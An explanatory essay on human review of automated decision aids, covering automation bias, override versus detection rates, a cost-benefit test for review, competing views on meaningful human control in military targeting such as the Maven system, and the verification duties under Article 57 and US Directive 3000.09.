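# Meaningful human review and automation bias in fast decisions: military targeting, trading and emergency dispatch

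## Decision aids, human review and how scrutiny is measured

A decision aid, which militaries usually call a "decision-support system", is software that recommends, ranks or flags something and leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use decision aids to mark suspect regions on brain scans, and armies use them to find targets. The US military's AI platform for finding targets, the Maven Smart System, draws on more than 179 data feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarised. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to favour it. Potential targets appeared on the screen, and the targeter clicked "accept, accept, accept", with little information about why the software had flagged them.

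The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models. Afterwards it could process 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. The US military maintains that a commander always makes the final decision. Manson worries that the process before that decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify what the software proposes.

A review rule requires a person to examine or approve a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. Many laws, directives and procedures contain such a rule. The rule is based on the assumption that the person will catch enough of the machine's mistakes to justify the time spent looking for them. People working at speed may not provide as much scrutiny as the rule requires.

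Researchers use "human oversight" to mean more than reviewing single recommendations. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, a radiologist who corrects one report and an engineer who watches for declining accuracy over many cases are both overseers. Unlike the engineer, a person reviewing single recommendations on screen often has to hurry.

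### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when each action needs their approval, and on the loop when actions go ahead unless they intervene. In the summer of 2020, at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, software scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and asked soldiers to confirm it as a target. The system messaged a rocket launcher only after they agreed, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The soldiers were in the loop because the launcher would not fire without their approval. If the system had messaged the launcher automatically while they held a cancel button, they would have been on the loop, and the launcher would have fired unless they stopped it.

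One process can contain both arrangements. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson said that the people building Maven counted six points in their decision cycle at which a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Saying there is "a human in the loop" therefore means little without specifying which step the person performs and what the software has already decided by then.

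Tempo is the speed at which decisions arrive compared with the time needed to check one properly. C4ISRNET quotes an ambitious target for Maven from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The system and its soldiers are meant to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* puts this at one decision every 3.6 seconds, which assumes the commander personally approves each one. Vision of Humanity also reports that 20 soldiers ran the system in exercises. If they split 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each soldier would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to compare a vehicle with a second image of it, but far too little to find out who is inside a building.

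An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that at high tempo a person in the loop, who must approve each action, becomes a bottleneck, and that commanders are in practice moving on the loop, where they supervise and can step in. This removes the bottleneck, but a supervisor watching a fast stream has no more time to look at each action than an approver had, and a bad action now goes ahead if the supervisor's attention lapses for a moment.

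### Errors of trust and errors of distrust

Psychologists described the problem with human checking before they named it automation bias. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where operators stood by to take over from automatic controls. Bainbridge observed that designers install such controls because they do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that they are working. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, and their 1996 chapter "Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids: Made for Each Other?" is the usual starting point for research on automation bias.

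Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Following an aid that is nearly always right is often sensible, so heavy reliance alone is not automation bias. The bias produces two kinds of error, which Skitka illustrates in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with a simulated flight task. Participants watched gauges while an aid announced events and told them which button to press. They made an omission error when a gauge entered its red zone, the aid gave no alert, and they did nothing. They made a commission error when the aid told them to press a button that the gauges gave no reason to press, and they pressed it.

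Most review rules address only commission errors. A requirement to approve each recommendation does not cover an emergency that the software never flags. An aid can also cause new errors and still be worth having. In Skitka's study, people using the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than people working without it, but they did better overall.

Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is reduced monitoring of a system that the operator trusts. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. But automation bias can also occur without complacency, as when an operator checks a gauge, sees that it contradicts the aid, and follows the aid anyway. A more prominent gauge might help a complacent operator who does not look at it, but it would do little for one who looks and still follows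 the aid.

People also err in the other direction. Algorithm aversion is distrust of automated advice beyond what its accuracy warrants, and experiments often measure it as the rejection of correct advice. Part of the cause may be how people treat advice from any source. According to *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (2020), they may discount it heavily even after learning that it is good, partly because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. People may also resist automation for motives that have little to do with its accuracy. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, and attributed this to the skill and status operators lose when their job is reduced to watching.

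### Why people defer

Much deference to decision aids starts from a reasonable calculation. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 100 recommendations and a proper check takes one minute. A reviewer who never misses an error will spend 100 minutes, on average, to find one. If the aid makes 5,000 recommendations a day, checking them all would take about 83 hours of work. Each check that finds no error makes the next one seem more wasteful. Bainbridge warned that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

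Bainbridge also drew on studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A busy targeting or dispatch screen differs because something is always happening on it, but the wrong recommendations that the reviewer is there to catch may still be rare.

Reviewers can also be unable to check the computer's work. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so Bainbridge concluded that the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. For a detailed check, the computer would have to use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even where this makes it less efficient. Few buyers of a system meant to save time will want that. Checking also adds to the workload.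 Bainbridge cites a study in which performance got worse with computer help because operators made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

Finally, responsibility feels shared. Skitka thought this plausible and asked participants whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers and saw a risk that each would leave the job to the other. Employers can also encourage reviewers to defer, for example with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Reviewers can blame the machine if they wrongly accept its recommendation but not if they wrongly override it, so the two mistakes feel different to them.

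### What an override rate can show

A reviewer who accepts nearly every recommendation may still be an effective safeguard, even if people tend to defer to decision aids. The override rate is the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that the reviewer rejects, while the detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches. These rates can differ widely, as the following example of two hypothetical reviewers shows.

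| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong ones caught | 30 | 9 |
| Right ones rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Override rate | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 90% |
| Errors that pass | 70 | 1 |

Reviewer A misses most of the machine's errors, and 60% of the recommendations A rejects are correct, although A looks more independent than reviewer B because A overrides the machine five times as often. B accepts 98.6% of recommendations, which is about what a careful person should do with an aid that is right 99% of the time.

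Even for a single aid, the override rate gives almost no information about the quality of review. A's 75 rejections could all have been of wrong recommendations, for a detection rate of 75%, or all of correct ones, for a detection rate of zero. A reviewer who rejected 75 recommendations at random would catch seven or eight errors on average.

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. Researchers can plant errors in an experiment, but in the field the truth may come out late or never, especially when a reviewer rejects an action and nobody learns what it would have done. In the interview with Hendrix, Manson said the US military would have to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many separate sources it uses to corroborate each target before outsiders could judge its vetting. Both measure effort. Three seconds and one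 source would rule out a proper check of most targets, but a reviewer can spend five minutes and still miss an error.

### When review helps

Catching errors is only one side of the account, because a reviewer can also introduce them. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task. It compares expected values, using each candidate's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often failures occur. The same reasoning gives a test for review, with a term added for delay. Review helps when the harm averted by catching wrong recommendations exceeds the harm done by rejecting right ones plus the cost of delay. For an average recommendation:

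**p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × L + c**

- p is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- d is the detection rate.
- H is the harm done when a wrong recommendation goes through.
- f is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects.
- L is the loss from rejecting a right one.
- c is the cost of the delay that review adds to each recommendation.

For reviewer A, p is 0.1, d is 0.3 and f is 45 out of 900, or 0.05, so the condition becomes 0.03H > 0.045L + c. Even if delay does no harm, A's review is worthwhile only if a wrong action is more than 1.5 times as bad as blocking a correct one, so it does net harm when the two are equally bad. If a wrong action is three times as bad, A's review prevents 0.045L more harm per recommendation than it causes, before counting delay, and is worthwhile as long as c is below 0.045L.

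Ordering reviewers to be more suspicious may not improve outcomes. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a reviewer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. Better information or training can help the reviewer tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Only lowering the threshold for rejection catches more errors but also blocks more good recommendations. If A, under such an order, catches 50 of the wrong recommendations and rejects 135 of the right ones, 20 fewer errors get through. But with H still at three times L, the gain before delay drops from 0.045L to 0.015L per recommendation.

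The value of a reviewer also depends on the decision aid. Under the same assumption about H, reviewer B gains only 0.022L per recommendation before delay, because B's aid makes few mistakes. If delay adds a loss of 0.03L, review by A is worth having and review by B is not, even though B is far better at the job. This may partly explain the mixed results that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found in research on human oversight.

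The formula assumes that a rejection stops the action, but the person must often then choose an alternative. A dispatcher who refuses the suggested ambulance, for example, must send another. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) considers an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone and accepts half of the aid's advice. If the user accepts or rejects advice regardless of whether it is sound, the pair will be right 65% of the time, which is worse than accepting everything. Using discretion is better than accepting everything only if, in the cases where the user rejects the advice, the user's own choice is right more often than the aid's would have been.

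Experiments can estimate d and f but not H and L, and two people who agree on how well a reviewer performs may still disagree on how many missed targets or late ambulances they would accept to avoid one mistake. The delay term also varies from case to case. A one-minute check makes almost no difference when the target is a bridge, but it may lose the whole opportunity when the target is a missile launcher about to move.

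## Three views of how much human review is enough

People who agree that a human should review a machine's recommendations may disagree about what the review is for. On the final-decision view, it is enough that an accountable person makes the final decision, and how deeply that person checks should depend on the circumstances. On the independent-judgment view, an approval counts only if the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to reach their own judgment. On the system-safeguard view, when decisions come fast, the main protection has to come from something other than case-by-case approval, such as limits on what the system may do or a decision not to use it.

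### An accountable person makes the final decision

In a video released on 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds. But he said "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. The US air campaign against Iran was then less than two weeks old, and US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. In April, Cooper told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

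Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made a similar case to a House subcommittee in May. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he credited Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets, and described Maven's engineers as building tools that "amplify human judgment". David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, draws the line between AI that supports the "kill chain", the process of finding and striking targets, and AI that controls it. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, he said the issue is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

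These statements specify who decides but not how much checking comes first, and people who hold the final-decision view have reasons for leaving that open.

One argument for relying on software without checking all its work is that commanders have never personally checked everything they approve. According to CSET, a 20-person team using Maven in exercises did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. No commander in 2003 could have repeated all that work, so commanders trusted their staff to be competent and to follow procedures for catching mistakes. Software that does part of the staff's work can earn trust in the same way. The older method also missed a great deal. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the military often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts to process it. Some of that information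 might have shown that civilians were nearby.

The right depth of checking also varies with the task, and sometimes a person should not intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 jet launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck. Under the pilot's manual, the pilot should stay out of the loop but watch closely, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that militaries have never had a general rule requiring human control when they delegate to machines. US policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that also appears in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

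Military targeting has other checks besides the final approval. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes six phases: defining objectives, developing and verifying targets, analysing which weapons would work, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. According to an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, in British practice a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should.

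The same article calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a pace widely cited for the war with Iran, leaves roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. If fifty teams split the work, each would have 72 minutes per target, and planners can vet an air base months before a war begins. A commander who approves a strike in ten seconds may be completing a long review or may be the only person who has looked at the target, so we can't judge the review by the approval time alone.

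Finally, delay can lead to deaths, because a launcher may fire during the few extra minutes spent checking it. Cooper said Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war. By mid-March at least seven US troops had died, some of them in a drone attack in Kuwait.

Critics dispute the comparison with staff work. A staff of 2,000 includes many people who might notice that a building on the target list has become a school, and replacing most of them with software removes most of those chances. The remaining checks may also not be independent. Suppose three people examine a target and each misses 30% of errors. If they work from different sources and their misses are unrelated, only 2.7% of errors get past all three. If they all look at the same outdated image, the second and third people catch few of the errors the first one missed, and the figure stays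 close to 30%.

Dorsey, drawing on joint work with legal scholar Marta Bo, describes a common assumption that errors in decision aids are not critical because a person will correct them later. But recent conflicts have shown a risk that militaries will use the software to select and even nominate targets, so it shapes what every later reviewer sees. Pentagon investigators have said that excessive reliance on Maven, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, contributed to what went wrong during the war on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*.

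Defenders of the final-decision view can reply that accountability gives commanders a reason to keep the earlier checks sound. Kahn expects militaries to assign responsibility for AI accidents as they do when ships run aground. He also thinks they are unusually well placed to prevent such accidents, because they can test equipment thoroughly and control how they train the people who use it. Accountability works well when failures are as visible as a grounded ship, but an army may never learn that a man it killed was not a fighter. The catapult example has a similar limit, since engineers can establish how reliable the flight computer is because every launch has an obvious result. The person in that example also stays out of the decision, so it is better evidence for automating a well-tested task than for the idea that a person's approval makes an untested one safe.

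Kahn does not believe that approval alone makes a system safe, and warns that placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. This more careful version of the final-decision view requires tested systems and trained users, which brings it close to its main rival. The two views still differ on whether commanders may decide how much checking is appropriate or must meet a minimum they cannot waive.

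### The reviewer can reach an independent judgment

The case for a minimum level of human review starts from international humanitarian law, which requires people who plan attacks to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, Human Rights Watch argues that this presupposes a decision-maker who can really exercise judgment, with the necessary "training, information, time, and procedures". In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly wants commanders and operators to have enough training, time, authority and institutional support to evaluate recommendations critically, and fears that human judgment will otherwise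 become "procedural rather than genuinely reflective".

A reviewer can fail for lack of any one of these conditions. Someone who has all afternoon but sees only the software's summary cannot discover that one of its sources is out of date. An analyst with every source but no legal training may recognise a building without knowing whether the law protects it. A junior officer may see the mistake but lack the power to stop the strike. Human Rights Watch particularly emphasises information. If the software misrepresents the situation in ways the screen does not show, the reviewer applies the law to an account they cannot check.

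Independent judgment also covers questions that the software may not cover. Dorsey worries that decision aids will reduce the weighing of civilian harm to arithmetic, for example by comparing an estimate of deaths with a preset casualty threshold. Deaths below the threshold may still be disproportionate to what the strike achieves. Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl took a similar position on the Red Cross's law and policy blog in 2024, which Dorsey summarises as saying that decision aids can provide valuable input on whether forces may lawfully target a person or object, but should never replace human judgment.

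On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard from five witnesses at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission had listed "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among its concerns. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses were Anna Mysyshyn, co-founder of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them spoke for the armed forces, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics want than of how commanders review targets.

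Of this view's conditions, time conflicts most directly with Cooper's account of hours becoming seconds. Attackers must take all "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. A crew facing an incoming missile can check less than a planner with a week. Human Rights Watch accepts this, but argues that an army cannot create the time pressure itself and then use it as an excuse. If a commander has only 20 seconds per target because the software produces targets faster than the staff can check them, the commander could have slowed the software or added staff. Human Rights Watch cites Dorsey and Bo on the legal difficulties that decision aids create at each stage of targeting.

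The distinction is hard to apply except in extreme cases. For example, commanders may say they need a fast campaign because the enemy will otherwise disperse its launchers. The time pressure then comes partly from the enemy and partly from a plan that only software made possible.

A writer in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, raises what may be the hardest problem for the independent-judgment view. Having a reviewer repeat the machine's work removes much of the reason for using the machine, but a reviewer who doesn't repeat it may serve little purpose. At Maven's reported 5,000 recommendations a day, spending ten minutes checking each one would take about 104 people a full working day.

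But a reviewer can sometimes reach an independent judgment without repeating the work. Software may search 100,000 images to find one missile launcher, and a person can then confirm it by looking at one or two of them. In such cases checking the target takes far less work than finding it, so the software still saves most of the labor even when the review is careful. Even 104 reviewers are far fewer than a staff of 2,000. The dilemma is much harder to resolve when checking takes nearly as much work as finding, as when software infers from phone records and movements that a man belongs to an armed group. To verify that inference, an analyst would have to go through much of the same material.

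A reviewer can also contribute knowledge the machine lacks. The *War on the Rocks* article imagines a lawful strike on an enemy commander who is secretly in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. Someone who knows about the talks can see a reason to hold back without rechecking the intelligence that located the compound. The Cipher Brief's writer agrees that in some work human reviewers catch mistakes that AI is structurally bad at recognising. He or she wants to keep reviewers in that work, but adds that such mistakes are becoming rarer.

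That still leaves the possibility that a reviewer has time, information, competence and authority, and misses the error anyway.

### Approval cannot be the main safeguard

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined that possibility as it applies to courts, police forces and welfare offices. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

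Green argues that none of these approaches provides reliable protection. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. People with discretion can override the algorithm, but Green reads most of the research as showing that they do this badly, rejecting good advice and accepting bad. Requirements for meaningful involvement are more ambitious. None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information for themselves. Yet the studies Green cites found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

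Green also concludes from this that weak oversight can be worse than useless, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court had doubts about the software's accuracy and fairness, but allowed it on condition that judges used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the software can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. Relying on judges' discretion allowed the court to approve COMPAS without resolving its doubts, but did not make the software any more accurate.

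Green applies the same reasoning to override rates. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they expect staff to reject its output regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

Human review also affects who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen by accident or by design. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, Elish's work challenges the common assurance that human judgment can always override automation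 as long as a human is in the loop.

Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a crime he had not committed. The police chief and the three companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the decision to use it was not the detective's. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible.

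This is a serious problem for the final-decision view, which depends on accountability to keep standards high. Punishing an operator who had no real chance of catching an error will not help the next operator catch one. It may also reduce the pressure on the people who could fix the system.

Green proposes moving the scrutiny earlier. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency would need approval to proceed.

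There are two good reasons not to accept all of this. First, poor review can still be worth having if a wrong action does enough harm. Green mentions one evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, and an agency's written justification cannot catch later errors in individual cases, such as a mistaken address. Second, officials cite human review in the documents when they defend algorithms, but this does not establish that they would have given up the algorithms without it.

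Green's position holds up better against the first point than the second. Green asks agencies to show that human review works before they rely on it, not simply to abandon it. That moves the burden of proof from a system's critics to the people who want to use it. But most of the evidence comes from government offices and laboratories, where people often have far longer to decide than a targeting officer or a dispatcher does. Less time should make review harder, though some fast checks, such as whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus, are much simpler than predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

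### Slow the system down or automate it within limits

People who distrust case-by-case approval draw opposite conclusions. Some want to slow the system down or stop using it. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asks companies and states to stop providing AI for the military kill chain. Human Rights Watch holds the independent-judgment view of what review requires, but it also wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It would lift the moratorium only if, among other conditions, systems ran at a speed and scale within their users' "cognitive capacities". Under that condition, reviewers' capacity would limit the pace, so an army that wanted more targets would have to train more reviewers.

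The usual objection is that opponents will not slow down. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that adversaries are developing weapons that fire automatically when a sensor detects movement. The *War on the Rocks* article replies that democracies also gain from restraint, because it holds alliances together and sustains public support for military operations. That reply is more convincing for a planned bombing campaign than for a ship under drone attack, where a slower response could lose the ship.

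Others would let the machine act within limits that people set beforehand, without a person approving each action, and check its record afterwards. The Cipher Brief's writer applies this argument first to cyber defence. According to an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If attackers need hours and a human takes a day to approve each repair, the repair comes too late.

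In such an arrangement, people might allow software to repair certain kinds of flaw on certain machines, require it to stop if more than a few machines fail, and check a sample of its repairs each week. Air defence systems already work similarly, completing engagements without human intervention according to parameters that people set in advance. Electronic trading firms use automatic limits to block orders that are too large. Militaries that keep a person in the loop may not intend to do so permanently. British officials have reportedly not ruled out more autonomy for ASGARD, a prototype targeting network that currently has a person in the loop.

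Limits work best when a machine can measure whether it is about to break them. Software can easily check whether an order exceeds $10 million, but it is much harder for it to assess whether a strike would cause excessive civilian harm, because that depends on the strike's military value. Audits come after the harm, which is a more serious weakness when the harm is a death than when it is a bad software repair that an engineer can usually undo. The Cipher Brief article recognises this difference and does not recommend a rush to full autonomy in lethal decisions. The case for automation is therefore strongest where people can define the limits precisely, discover mistakes quickly and reverse them.

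A compromise is to redesign review so that it can keep up with fast decisions. The *War on the Rocks* article proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgments must stay with humans, and use a second AI system to challenge each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. A commander would then see the best arguments against a strike alongside the recommendation for it. The article concedes that questioning the machine's reasoning could use up the time the machine saves, and that the software may have narrowed the options before a commander sees them. A second system that relies on the same faulty data could also miss the same mistakes.

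### Four questions that divide the three views

Cooper's assurance meets the rules if they require only that a responsible person approve each action, in which case critics would need to get the law changed. But if the duty to verify a target includes having enough time and information to do so, some very fast approvals are already unlawful, no matter who gives them.

Which view is right also depends on whether people catch errors at speed. If reviewers detect most errors in a few seconds, quick approval is a real safeguard. If they need more time or better information to do so, that supports the independent-judgment view. If they miss most errors even under good conditions, Green is right to look for the main safeguard elsewhere.

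Practice may differ from both the rules and the experiments. The final-decision view depends on earlier checks that outsiders rarely see, so it matters whether staff carry them out when a campaign speeds up. It also matters whom organisations punish after a failure, because if Elish is right, the nearest operator will probably take more than a fair share of the blame.

Green calls it an open empirical question whether human review can be improved, but sees promise in some methods, such as making people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. If such methods help reviewers catch more errors without rejecting more good advice or taking much longer, armies and emergency services could have both speed and independent judgment. Otherwise, the choice is between slowing the machine to a pace people can follow and letting it act within limits.

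## What military rules require of the person who approves

A person who approves a strike recommended by software must follow the law of war, which governs every attack. They may also have to follow national policies on autonomous weapons, which govern only certain kinds of equipment. The law of war is stricter about checking the target, and it applies whether the recommendation comes from software or a junior officer. But it sets no minimum time or required number of sources, so people who hold either the final-decision view or the independent-judgment view can appeal to it.

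### The duty to verify a target

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this article, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective and not civilians or civilian property. The article also requires feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and bans attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm.

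Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), wrote in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that a commander may attack only once convinced, on all the information available, that the target is military. If there is doubt, someone must obtain more information first, and bombing on mere suspicion is itself a violation. The duty is demanding, but it concerns effort rather than results, so a commander who checks properly and is still wrong has not broken it.

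Some decision aids attach a score to each recommendation, such as rating a building as 80% likely to be a weapons store. If the score is accurate, one in five buildings with that rating is something else. Article 57 doesn't set a required percentage, so the score alone can't settle whether the commander is convinced or only suspicious. If a second satellite image could resolve the doubt and there is time to get one, the commander has to ask for it.

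The law does not require commanders to do all this checking themselves. Quéguiner notes that those who decide on attacks nearly always rely on indirect information from intelligence and reconnaissance services. An intelligence service is responsible if it supplies unreliable information, and commanders are responsible if they decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. This supports defenders of the final-decision view, who compare software to staff work. The comparison is imperfect, because an army can discipline an officer for a careless report but cannot discipline a program. Responsibility for bad output has to fall on the people who built the software, tested it or chose to rely on it. A commander who has never learned how often the software is wrong may struggle to show that relying on it was reasonable.

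The duty also continues after approval. If time passes between planning and attack, the attacker must update the information in case the target has changed. This matters for target lists that planners vet months before a war, because what is in a building can change in that time.

People who carry out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Quéguiner gives the example of a tank driver ordered to fire at a bridge who notices that fleeing civilians have taken refuge under it. The driver must at least hold fire until the civilians can leave, or ask superiors to confirm the order in the new circumstances. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who sees a playground in the image but approves the strike because the software's confidence is high has probably broken the law. If the reviewer never opened the image, the legality of the approval depends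 on whether it was feasible to open it.

More than 170 states, including Britain, are parties to the protocol. The US signed but never ratified it, and neither Iran nor Israel is a party. All three may still have the same duty under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Quéguiner argues that the duty to verify targets was already part of the law when diplomats wrote it into Article 57, although the ICRC's commentary on the protocol supports the view that it was new.

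### Whether a commander can plead lack of time

The word "feasible" excuses armed forces from doing the impossible, but states have disagreed about what else it excuses. When Britain signed the protocol, its delegation took the word to mean whatever was practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including those relevant to the success of military operations. This definition seemed to let an army put its military interests ahead of civilians' safety. When Britain ratified the protocol, it amended its declaration to include humanitarian considerations as well.

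An attacker may check a target faster if it appears suddenly, as a mobile missile launcher does. Staff can then apply criteria they chose in advance instead of following the full procedure. Quéguiner maintains that even the fast procedure must allow for practical precautions, and cites Human Rights Watch research on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to that research, US estimates of likely civilian harm usually worked fairly well for planned targets. For sudden targets, staff had no time to make the estimates precise enough, and the bombing was often disproportionate.

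US forces in Iraq also attacked buildings because intercepted satellite phone signals, among other evidence, led them to believe that a senior Iraqi leader was inside. Quéguiner points out that locating a phone may not locate its owner, who might have changed phones. Software that infers who someone is from phone records can make the same mistake, and a hurried reviewer has little chance of noticing it.

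The law is less clear when the attacker causes the hurry. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. Article 57 does not address this directly, but it gives the argument some support. The duty to verify applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, so it can cover the officer who decides how many targets the staff will process each day. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all "military operations". According to Quéguiner, this requirement has legal force of its own and covers more than attacks. The ICRC commentary defines military operations as any activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, which could include setting the pace of a targeting team.

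Suppose six analysts review 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which gives them 12 minutes for each. The commander then lets the software produce 960 recommendations a shift, and the time for each falls to three minutes. Nothing about the enemy or the targets has changed, so it is hard to see why a 12-minute check is no longer feasible. The commander could find more analysts, or leave 720 recommendations for later. If some of the 960 are launchers about to move, there is a good reason to give them only three minutes each, but that reason does not apply to an ammunition depot that has stood in one place for years.

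A commander might answer that the campaign will succeed only if it destroys every depot on the first day. That argument would carry considerable weight under Britain's original reading of "feasible", but Article 57 does not specify how much weight to give it. Lack of time is therefore a good defence for a hurried strike on a launcher about to fire, but a poor one for a strike on a depot that could wait. Most real disputes are likely to fall between these two cases.

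### What US Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate levels" or "human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for reusing the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it.

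The phrase is left open because the appropriate level of judgment depends on the situation. The directive makes it easier to field supervised defences that select and engage incoming weapons by themselves when an attack on a base or ship is too fast or too large for people to handle one shot at a time. An officer who switches on such a system and watches it may be exercising an appropriate level of judgment. That would be far too little judgment for bombing a city, so a single definition would have to be either very long or very vague.

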